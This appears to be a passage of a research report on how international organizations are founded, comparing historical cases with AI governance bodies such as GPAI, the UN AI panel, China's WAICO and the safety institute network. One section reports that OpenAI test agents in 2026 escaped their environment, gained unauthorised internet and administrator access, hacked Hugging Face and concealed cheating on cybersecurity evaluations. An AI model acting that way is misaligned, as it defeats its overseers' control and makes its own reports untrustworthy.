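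Changing the Chicago Convention itself took much longer. Eight months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, ICAO's members adopted an amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. But the amendment needed 102 ratifications and did not enter into force until 1998.

### Health rules after SARS and Covid-19

Before the respiratory disease SARS spread from China in 2003, WHO's rules required countries to report outbreaks of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had called for a revision in 1995, but progress was slow. During the SARS outbreak, WHO used unofficial reports and advised travellers to avoid affected places, although the rules gave it no clear authority to do either. In May 2003 its members endorsed the use of unofficial reports.

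Two years later they adopted new International Health Regulations. A country that assesses an event and finds it might become an international emergency must tell WHO within 24 hours. WHO can ask a government about unofficial reports, and its director-general can declare an emergency even if that government objects. WHO's constitution makes such regulations binding on every member that does not opt out in time, so they took effect in June 2007 without members having to ratify them. But WHO still could not send investigators into a country without its permission, and its recommendations on travel and trade were not binding.

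Covid-19 exposed these limits. In 2021 an independent panel that WHO had set up at its members' request recommended that WHO be given access to outbreak sites at short notice. Governments did not accept this, but in 2024 they amended the regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The United States rejected the amendments in 2025 and left WHO in January 2026.

WHO's members also adopted a pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. It explicitly gives WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations. States cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, as well as the vaccines and treatments developed from them. After that, 60 states must ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

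Negotiators missed their original target of May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, what countries must do when they detect one, and which laboratories and databases would take part (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November they recommitted to finishing by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

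### Naming users of chemical weapons

The OPCW set up a fact-finding team in 2014 to establish whether chemical attacks had taken place in Syria, but the team had no authority to name those responsible. A joint body of the UN and the OPCW had that authority from 2015, and it blamed both the Syrian government and the Islamic State group. Russia ended the joint body's mandate in late 2017 by vetoing its renewal in the Security Council.

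In March 2018 attackers used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and in April a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria. Britain and its allies called a special session of the OPCW's members. On 27 June the members voted 82 to 24 to have the organization's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. They also allowed the staff to help other countries investigate attacks on their own territory, if those countries asked.

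Russia argued that this changed the Chemical Weapons Convention and therefore required an amendment. The majority treated it as a way of carrying out the existing ban, so a two-thirds vote was enough and no government had a veto. A new investigation team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in its first report, in April 2020. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights, but could not impose criminal penalties on anyone.

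### Why being prepared was not enough

| Crisis | What already existed | Main result | How members approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Voluntary IAEA guidelines | Conventions on notification and assistance | New treaties |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme, 1991 | Unused right to special inspections | Wider IAEA inspections | Board decisions, then a protocol with each state |
| SARS, 2003 | Revision under way since 1995 | Wider reporting duties | Vote, with a right to opt out |
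| Fukushima, 2011 | Review missions by invitation | Voluntary action plan | Vote |
| Chemical attacks, 2017–2018 | OPCW fact-finding team | Power to name attackers | Vote interpreting the convention |

In most of these cases, a crisis increased support for an old proposal or gave experienced staff new work. Large organizations nearly always have drafts and specialists available, so these cases are weaker evidence that preparation helps than they seem. Amano also had a specific proposal and a staff who already carried out safety reviews, but governments refused to make the reviews compulsory. The outcomes differed partly because the new powers would affect different states. The states with the most influence over the NPT had exempted themselves from its inspections, while the United States would have been subject to the Swiss amendment on reactors.

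The rules for approving new powers also mattered. A majority of OPCW members could act despite Russia's opposition, and WHO's regulations could bind countries that didn't reject them. The Additional Protocol gave inspectors more access than the OPCW decision or the WHO regulations did, but a government could avoid it by not signing.

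## AI bodies founded between 2018 and 2026

Governments have founded several international bodies for AI, in much the same ways as in other fields. Canada and France led an informal partnership, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel by resolution, and China sponsored a treaty organization with 38 founding members. National AI safety institutes have also formed a network. None of these bodies can inspect an AI company or bind a government. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. Governments have since discussed AI risks much more but have not given any of these bodies new powers.

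### A partnership modelled on the climate panel

Technology ministers from the G7 countries proposed international governance of AI at a meeting in Japan in 2016, according to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), from the American think tank Brookings. Canada took up the idea during its G7 presidency in 2018. With France, it proposed an International Panel on AI modeled on the IPCC. Canada had some of the world's best-known AI researchers, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted his country to become an AI power.

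When G7 leaders discussed the plan in Biarritz in August 2019, every member except the United States supported it. Canada and France saw the panel partly as a check on the American preference for leaving AI to the market. The United States joined in 2020, in part to shape the new body and to build a coalition to isolate China. The Trump administration did not want the body associated with the climate panel, so the International Panel became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States also supported placing its secretariat at the OECD and basing its work on the OECD's non-binding AI principles of 2019.

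The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) opened in June 2020 with 15 founding members. Canada and France had wanted an independent institution that they would lead, and they kept much of the control. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups where experts did the substantive work, and the other members felt the body did not belong to them.

This structure also made it hard to raise money, because governments find it almost impossible to fund another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Brookings blames the uncertain budget for high staff turnover. It estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

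GPAI's most serious problem was its mandate. Many of its experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that officials would make AI policy at the OECD or the European Commission, and that GPAI should only supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts became frustrated and produced little of use. Meanwhile, the OECD's staff and advisers wrote a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems.

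In July 2024 the OECD announced that GPAI would merge with its own AI work. By then GPAI had grown to 29 members, including India, Brazil and Senegal, and the merger created a group of 44 countries under the GPAI name. France had said in 2019 that the panel would eventually propose guidelines for developing AI. It never got that role because several of its most powerful members did not want a group of experts to have it.

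### Why the UN chose a panel and not an agency

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in 2023, with members from governments, companies and universities. Its interim report that December listed seven functions for international institutions in order of difficulty, from assessing the science to enforcing norms. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the body considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being. It said that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Its immediate proposals were more modest, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

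A few days later all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They needed another 11 months to negotiate the terms, and the General Assembly founded both on 26 August 2025.

The panel's 40 members serve as individual experts. They report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and can publish shorter briefs on new problems. Their mandate excludes military uses, the part of the subject that governments guard most closely.

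The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024 but opposed the panel in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against. The United States could not stop the panel from forming, but it is home to most of the leading AI companies, and the panel has no way to make the country or those companies cooperate.

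The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, and the panel presented its preliminary report there. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organizations attended. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue is for discussion and cannot adopt binding rules.

Oweke, who helped secure both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that governments can review them only in 2027 or 2028. He thinks a review could give them "more teeth" to work on norms and principles. He expects the UN to change little until then. Member states can propose separate resolutions at any time.

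AI companies have a forum of their own at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. The agency launched an AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 with more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. At their first meeting, the members called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI. Oweke complains that technology companies have urged governments to cooperate on AI safety but have hardly taken part in UN discussions of it.

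### China's treaty organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to join (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

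On 16 July 2026, less than a year after Li's speech, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The IAEA's founders took almost three years to get from Eisenhower's speech to a signed statute, but they had to agree on who would inspect whom and who would sit on a powerful board. WAICO's founders seem to have accepted very few obligations.

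China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement covers the organization's purposes, functions, organs, decision-making and membership, according to *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese state television outlet 央视新闻.

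The same report lists three areas of work for WAICO. The first priority is to help developing countries build AI capabilities through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage open-source projects. The third is to support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, also lists harmonizing technical standards and making AI systems from different countries work together.

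None of this is regulation. 央视新闻 calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining will not unnecessarily constrain countries' AI development or stop them from working with others. The IAEA also attracted members by offering technology, but its statute required countries that received this help to accept inspections. Nothing in the Chinese accounts of WAICO suggests a similar condition.

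### Who joined and who stayed out

The first signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States and Canada were not among them. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela and counts another 10 African and 12 Asian countries. If China is not one of those 12, the total is 29 and includes no member of the European Union. Many governments sent representatives to Shanghai but did not sign. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations attended the AI conference that followed the ceremony, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

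Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November China counted 38 founding members.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Its legislature did so on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). In 1948 the other signatories of the trade charter waited for its American sponsor to ratify, which it never did. WAICO's members do not face that uncertainty. Later in November, Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Казаков's report for Russian state television, *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

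WAICO had not yet begun its regular work when China ratified. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China would push to get it running and focus on practical cooperation with the Global South, meaning mostly poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

WAICO's supporters present it as a remedy for unequal representation. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, argues that AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and gives developing countries far too little say. Xi called the founding "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres, who attended, said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed a say.

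Others see a contest over who writes the rules. *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, a 2025 article in the Indian magazine Outlook Business, described the proposal as a response to rule-making led by the United States. Both descriptions can be accurate. Many of the members do lack influence in Western-led bodies such as GPAI, and China gains influence by providing an alternative. For control of the most advanced AI, though, it matters more that WAICO includes only one of the two leading AI powers. A system for inspecting the most capable AI could not work without the United States, although an organization for training and sharing technology can, as ICAO did without the Soviet Union.

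### A network of testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Governments at the summit also supported an international report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN panel. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed that such institutes should cooperate.

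The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union, but not China.

The institutes have mainly worked on how to test AI. In their first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same kinds of test on one of Meta's language models, covering general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that apparently small differences in method could change the results. This is a practical obstacle to any future inspection system, because a company and an inspector could test the same model and disagree in good faith about whether it met a standard. A later exercise tested AI agents, covering risks such as fraud, leaks of sensitive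 information and cybersecurity.

Unlike the bank supervisors in Basel, the institutes generally depend on companies to give them access. They have also had to adapt to changes in government policy. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The word "safety" was dropped from the network's name, but its members still test advanced models.

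| | GPAI | UN scientific panel | WAICO | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Canada and France | UN secretary-general | China | Britain and the United States |
| First serious proposal | 2018 | December 2023, in outline | July 2025 | May 2024 |
| Agreed text | June 2020 | August 2025 | July 2026 | November 2024 |
| Entry into force | None needed | None needed | Ratification began in November 2026 | None needed |
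| First operational act | First summit, December 2020 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | Not yet operating in early November 2026 | Joint testing, November 2024 |
| Powers at founding | Assessing evidence and developing tools | Assessing evidence | Technical assistance and voluntary standards | Comparing test methods |

### AI agents that escaped their tests

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which carried the UN's report of the brief, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not meant for communication between agents. The agents gained internet and administrator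 access without permission, and some of their activity reached one of OpenAI's research clusters. They also concealed attempts to cheat on cybersecurity evaluations.

The panel partly blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity. It also warned that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Bengio said researchers had long identified three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this case, all three had occurred together outside a laboratory.

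The panel published the brief on 21 September, about two months after the hack. The IPCC could hardly have moved so fast with its line-by-line approval. The panel also looked at incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, though one member, Qinghua Lu, cautioned that these practices might not be enough for more capable agents. The panel could not require OpenAI or anyone else to adopt the practices.

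The UN General Assembly opened its annual debate the same week, and 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI. Only five delegations had done so four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Company leaders were also asking for restraint. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had called on AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis said they supported the idea but did not help work out the details.

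### The Security Council and a channel to Beijing

On 23 September France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a ministerial briefing on the risks of the most advanced AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. That day the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

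France argued that the Council was entitled to deal with AI because the technology puts dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry within reach of more people. The argument mattered because the Council's decisions can bind every state.

The United States and China took opposite positions, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that talks between governments about AI must not "drift toward global governance". The Chinese ambassador supported global governance of AI, as his government has repeatedly done. Each country has a veto in the Council, so the United States alone can block binding measures there. China supports global governance in principle, but it may not let foreign inspectors into its own AI companies, and WAICO does not ask it to.

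Three days later, after a summit in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments announced a more limited agreement. They would set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The one-page Chinese statement contained few details.

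The channel has no separate organs or staff, so it is not an international organization. It also seems to demand less than the notification treaty that governments adopted after Chernobyl. Its advantage over WAICO and the network of institutes is that it includes both leading AI powers. The United States could accept it while rejecting global governance, because it commits only two governments to talk and gives no third party any authority.

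### A shock without a founding so far

The incidents cannot explain why governments founded the existing AI bodies. GPAI, the UN panel and the network already existed. China had proposed WAICO a year earlier, and the Chinese accounts of the signing stressed development and representation. The incidents did give the panel a subject for its first brief and the Council a reason to meet. They may also have made the US–China channel easier to agree on, but that summit also covered trade and military communications, so it is hard to know how much they contributed.

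In November Guterres called for a framework within a year, arguing that international oversight was needed to keep humanity in control of AI (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). A secretary-general can propose an organization but cannot sponsor it as the United States sponsored the IAEA, because he has no AI industry to open to inspection and little money to offer.

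Friederike Schüür, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, suggests that the UN concentrate on problems that countries cannot handle alone, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would require less of governments than inspection would, and it would build on what the United States and China have already agreed to discuss. But Oweke thinks any UN role beyond hosting discussions would require convincing the American government and its allies of the UN's value, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

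## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The United States, alone or with others, sponsored nine of the 17 organizations and planned organizations in the table below. It also belonged to the groups of large economies that founded three more.

| Organization | Main sponsor | Route | Powers at founding | Powers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | United States | Treaty | Sets standards; states must report departures from them | Also audits safety and security |
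| Atomic Development Authority | United States | Treaty; no agreed text | Would have owned uranium mines and dangerous plants | None |
| GATT | United States | Treaty, with provisional application | Trade rules with weak enforcement | Gave way in 1995 to the WTO, which had stronger powers over disputes |
| ITO | United States | Treaty; never in force | Would have administered rules on trade, investment and employment | None |
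| IAEA | United States | Treaty | Inspects projects it assists or that states submit | Inspects declared nuclear material in nearly all NPT members without nuclear weapons |
| Codex Commission | European food officials | FAO and WHO resolutions | Sets voluntary food standards | Same, but the standards count in WTO disputes |
| IEA | United States | OECD decision and treaty | Requires oil stocks and emergency sharing | Mostly coordinates the release of stocks |
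| Basel Committee | G10 central banks | Informal | Exchanges information | Sets standards and reviews members' rules |
| IPCC | US agencies, WMO and UNEP | Resolutions | Assesses evidence | Same |
| FATF | G7 | Informal | Studies money laundering and makes recommendations | Also evaluates countries and lists deficient ones |
| UNSCOM | United States and Security Council allies | Security Council decision | Inspects and destroys Iraqi weapons | None; a new commission took over in 1999 |
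| OPCW | United States and Soviet Union | Treaty | Inspects weapons sites and factories | Also names users of chemical weapons |
| UNAIDS | WHO's members and donors | ECOSOC resolution | Coordinates UN agencies | Same, with half the staff |
| CTBTO | No constant sponsor | Treaty; not in force | Would monitor and inspect | Its preparatory commission only monitors |
| FSB | G20 | Informal | Coordinates regulators and reviews members | Same |
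| UN scientific panel on AI | UN secretary-general | General Assembly resolution | Assesses evidence | Same |
| WAICO | China | Treaty | Offers technical help and voluntary standards | Not yet operating in early November 2026 |

ICAO, the IAEA, the Basel Committee, FATF and the OPCW all gained powers after they opened, and GATT's members created a stronger successor. The two scientific panels have the same powers as when they began.

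### Fast and slow foundings

The next table counts calendar months. It gives a range where the exact month of a step is uncertain.

| Organization | First serious proposal | Agreed text | Entry into force | First operational act | Months, proposal to text | Months, text to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | March 1944 | December 1944 | April 1947 | Provisional body, summer 1945; ICAO, April 1947 | 9 | 6–8; 28 |
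| Atomic Development Authority | March 1946 | None | Never | None | – | – |
| GATT | December 1945 | October 1947 | Never; provisional from January 1948 | January 1948 | 22 | 3 |
| ITO | December 1945 | March 1948 | Never | None | 27 | – |
| IAEA | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | October 1957 | 34 | 12 |
| Codex Commission | 1961 | November 1961 (FAO); May 1963 (WHO) | None needed | June 1963 | Up to 10, to FAO's vote | 19, from FAO's vote |
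| IEA | December 1973 | November 1974 | January 1976; provisional from November 1974 | November 1974 | 11 | 0 |
| Basel Committee | Late 1974 | End of 1974 | None needed | February 1975 | Under 4 | 2 |
| IPCC | 1986 | June 1987 | None needed | November 1988 | 6–17 | 17 |
| FATF | July 1989 | July 1989 | None needed | 1990 | 0 | 6–17 |
| UNSCOM | March 1991 | April 1991 | None needed | June 1991 | 1 | 2 |
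| OPCW | 1972 | September 1992 | April 1997 | June 1997 | About 240 | 57 |
| UNAIDS | May 1993 | July 1994 | No ratification needed | July 1995 | 14 | 12 |
| CTBTO | 1954 | September 1996 | Not yet | None; commission staff from March 1997 | About 510 | – |
| FSB | November 2008 | April 2009 | None needed | April 2009 | 5 | 0 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | December 2023 | August 2025 | None needed | July 2026 | 20 | 11 |
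| WAICO | July 2025 | July 2026 | Not yet in early November 2026 | None by early November 2026 | 12 | – |

How long governments took to agree on a text depended largely on what powerful states would have to accept. Seven texts took 11 months or less, and none of them gave inspectors new access to a major power's weapons sites or factories. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests did give inspectors such access, and they took decades. The number of governments that had to agree also mattered. The UN's AI panel has no power over anyone, but its terms had to satisfy a General Assembly of 193 members.

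The longest intervals depend on when one starts counting. The chemical weapons treaty took 101 months from the American draft of April 1984. The test ban took less than three years from the start of formal talks in 1994, about as long as the IAEA's statute took. Governments spent most of the earlier decades disagreeing about whether to accept inspection or a complete ban at all, and much less time writing the final text.

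How soon an organization started work after its founding text was agreed depended more on whether interim arrangements had staff, money and a first task ready than on whether the text needed ratification. GATT and the IEA started within three months because governments applied the treaties provisionally and borrowed an existing secretariat. ICAO had a provisional organization, and the IAEA and the OPCW had preparatory commissions. The four bodies that began with resolutions of UN organizations needed no ratification, but they still took 11 to 19 months to start work.

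### Sponsors and their rivals

Sponsors usually expected a specific benefit. The United States wanted landing places for its airlines in 1944, an answer to Soviet disarmament campaigns in 1953, and cooperation among oil importers in 1973. In the Basel talks, it wanted foreign banks to face the same capital requirements as American banks.

An agreement could benefit the country as a whole and still fail to win approval at home. Leading American business groups opposed the trade charter, which failed in Congress, while chemical companies lobbied for the chemical weapons treaty, which the Senate approved. The two cases also differed in other ways, but in both, industry's position gave legislators a reason to act as they did.

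A sponsor could start an organization without its main rival when the organization's benefits did not depend on the rival's territory or conduct. ICAO and GATT started without the Soviet Union, and the IEA without France. The Soviet Union joined the IAEA negotiations after the Americans had begun drafting without it. A ban on chemical weapons needed both superpowers from the beginning, because each had a large stockpile.

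A rival that is included can also obstruct decisions, especially if the members decide by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal group that coordinates export controls on arms and sensitive technology. The OPCW's members can decide by vote, and they overruled Russia in 2018.

### Narrow mandates and what founders left out

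A narrow mandate can still include strong powers. UNSCOM dealt only with one country's banned weapons, but it could destroy them. The IEA's founders were concerned almost entirely with oil emergencies, yet they accepted binding duties. The trade charter, by contrast, failed partly because it was broad.

Founders also won agreement by leaving out the most disputed issue. ICAO got no power over commercial routes, and the IAEA could not inspect the great powers' weapons programmes. The climate convention set no binding emissions targets. Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty instead kept inspections compulsory but let governments protect secrets at the inspected sites.

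Some of these gaps later narrowed, for example when the NPT extended IAEA inspections to whole countries. But ICAO never gained authority over routes, and industrialized countries, having accepted binding emissions targets at Kyoto, did not accept them in Paris. Governments postponed these questions without assurance that later negotiators would settle them, and states that had objected at the founding often continued to object.

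### Why powerful states accept limits

Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, emphasizes that institutions bind their members. In his theory, a country that emerges from a major war with a large lead over others can use institutions to preserve its advantage. It accepts some limits on its own power, which makes weaker states less afraid of it. In return, they accept rules that may still favour it after its lead shrinks.

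GATT fits this theory well. The United States had the world's largest economy but accepted the same basic rule against discrimination as its partners. The NPT fits only partly, because it preserved the nuclear powers' advantage and placed few limits on them. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly, a much larger concession, but the Soviet Union did not want to lock in its own inferiority. The trade charter shows a weakness in the theory, which treats the leading state as a single actor. American negotiators offered the bargain, but Congress would not approve it.

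In a second theory, set out in *Ruling the World*, Gruber argues that voluntary membership does not prove that every member benefits. Some states have "go-it-alone power": they would gain from an arrangement even if others stayed out. Once they create it, the others can no longer keep the status quo. Those states may join because being excluded would be worse, even if they would have preferred that the organization never existed. Gruber's later chapter, *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, applies this reasoning to Europe's monetary system, whose architects could remove the status quo as an option.

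The Basel accord is the closest match among the founding cases. Once the United States and Britain had a joint capital standard, the other members had to consider what would happen to their banks if they stayed out. The United States itself faced similar pressure when the chemical weapons treaty was about to take effect. The Soviet decision to join the IAEA talks fits less well. The Americans were ready to go ahead alone, but the Soviet Union gained a permanent place on the Board and a chance to influence inspections in other countries, so it may have lost nothing by joining.

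Other states could tolerate exclusion. France had its own arrangements with oil producers and stayed out of the IEA for almost 18 years. No group of states could make the test ban effective without the remaining nuclear powers. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's insights into why states join but disagrees with his explanation of why they have become less likely to combine against stronger powers. A large state can also respond to exclusion by founding its own organization, as China did with WAICO after other governments left it out of GPAI and the network of AI safety institutes.

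*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013) explains how an organization can remain acceptable to both strong and weak members. Formal votes decide ordinary business, and weaker states get more of them than their power would suggest. When a powerful state's interests are strongly affected, the others let it take temporary control through informal means, such as lobbying the organization's head or influencing the agenda. They tolerate this because the powerful state could otherwise leave. But if it interferes too often, membership stops being worthwhile for the others.

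The theory implies that informal influence should be strongest where officials have wide discretion and weakest where judges must give legal reasons for their decisions. UNSCOM broadly fits, because it relied on experts and intelligence that governments supplied. The donors' power over UNAIDS is related, since they did not need a vote to use it.

The Security Council veto is a formal right, so it does not illustrate Stone's theory. The OPCW vote of 2018 is a partial counterexample to the theory, because a majority overrode Russia on a matter it cared about intensely and Russia did not leave. Stone might answer that Russia was not the organization's leading power, but that answer would make the theory harder to test unless researchers decide in advance which states count as powerful.

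These theories are compatible. Ikenberry explains why a strong state makes an offer, Gruber why others accept it, and Stone how both sides manage the relationship afterwards. None of them explains much about UNAIDS or the Codex Commission, where international officials and technical experts did more of the design work.

### How often organizations die or stop working

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study of organizational deaths covers 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them, or 39 per cent, no longer existed. These had lasted 23 years on average, and about half had ended within two decades of their founding. Deaths were most common around the world wars and rose again after the Cold War. Her later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause.

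Deaths of organizations are hard to count. Successors replaced 61 of the 218 organizations, and another 40 merged with or joined existing ones, so some of their work continued. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, writes that organizations very rarely die outright. One of her examples is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to administer the Marshall Plan. It lost its main purpose when the aid ended, but its members kept meeting and turned it into the OECD in 1961. The OECD later hosted the IEA and provided offices for FATF.

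Dijkstra and Debre found in *The Death of Major International Organizations* that major organizations die at a considerably lower rate than minor ones, though 21 have died since 1815. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. But organizations tend to survive when the dominant state in their region withdraws, and that state often returns after reforms. This is only a correlation, and dominant states may be more likely to leave organizations that are strong enough to survive without them.

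An organization can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organizations from 1950 onward. She classified about 52 per cent as alive, meaning that they met at least once a year and made some progress toward their goals. About 10 per cent were essentially dead, and 38 per cent were "zombies", which kept operating but made little progress. Organizations were more likely to be active if they could attract talented staff and let them make policy independently. Gray argues that the location of the headquarters matters because it affects who is willing to work there.

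Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that organizations with several broad functions were less likely to die than those with a narrow purpose, probably because they could move into new work. A narrow mandate may help founders reach agreement but leave the organization vulnerable when its task ends. Organizations with many members were also more likely to survive, though this may be because successful organizations attract more members.

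### The growth of informal bodies

Since 1990, states have founded many more informal bodies than formal organizations. In *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, Manulak and Snidal count an increase from 27 informal bodies to more than 140, and from 320 formal organizations to 340.

The number of international organizations that count as informal depends on the definition. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal 2020) counts groups of high-level state representatives that meet repeatedly but have neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (Roger and Rowan 2022) includes any organization that states founded with a non-binding agreement, even if it has a secretariat. By this second definition, about one third of operating international organizations are informal.

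Vabulas and Snidal found that informal bodies last surprisingly well. Only 19 of the 149 in their dataset had ended without a replacement, although many were young and had had less time to fail. About 32 per cent of the informal bodies dealt mainly with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal organizations. Governments may prefer to discuss security informally because they can keep information secret and avoid giving authority to international officials.

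Only 11 of these 149 informal bodies gained both a treaty and a secretariat, and the process took more than 20 years on average. One took 122 years to become the Organization of American States. But the Basel Committee and FATF gained considerable influence without a treaty.

Roger's *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016) adds that states often disagree about how formal a body should be, and that power helps determine whose preference prevails. His book *The Origins of Informality* attributes the recent shift toward informal organizations mainly to domestic changes in powerful states, especially political polarization and the growth of regulatory agencies. GATT and the Basel Committee fit this explanation, since both often let officials act without waiting for their legislatures.

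### The problem of studying survivors

Of the 17 organizations in the tables, 13 have begun work, and only two of those, GATT and UNSCOM, have since ended. That is 15 per cent, compared with 39 per cent in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study. The comparison is rough because her study leaves out informal bodies and organizations that other organizations created, such as UNAIDS. But it suggests that the well-known cases give too favourable a picture of survival. They also include few of the organizations that Gray would call zombies.

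Many of the surviving organizations began with a narrow mandate, but forgotten ones may have done so too. To know whether a narrow mandate helps, researchers would need a list of serious proposals, including those that never reached a conference. The large datasets cover only organizations that came into existence, so they cannot show what share of proposals succeed. Historians know a great deal about the failed proposals for atomic control and a trade charter because the United States sponsored both. Failed proposals from smaller states have probably left fewer records.

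There are also too few cases to separate the possible causes. The chemical weapons treaty, for example, followed a change in Soviet policy, trial inspections and the Gulf War, and no similar treaty followed only one of the three.

The cases also influenced one another. GATT took its rules from the draft trade charter, and the OPCW's designers used the IAEA as a model, as Wasil and colleagues note. If two organizations share a feature, the founders of the later one may have copied it without knowing whether it had helped the earlier one succeed.

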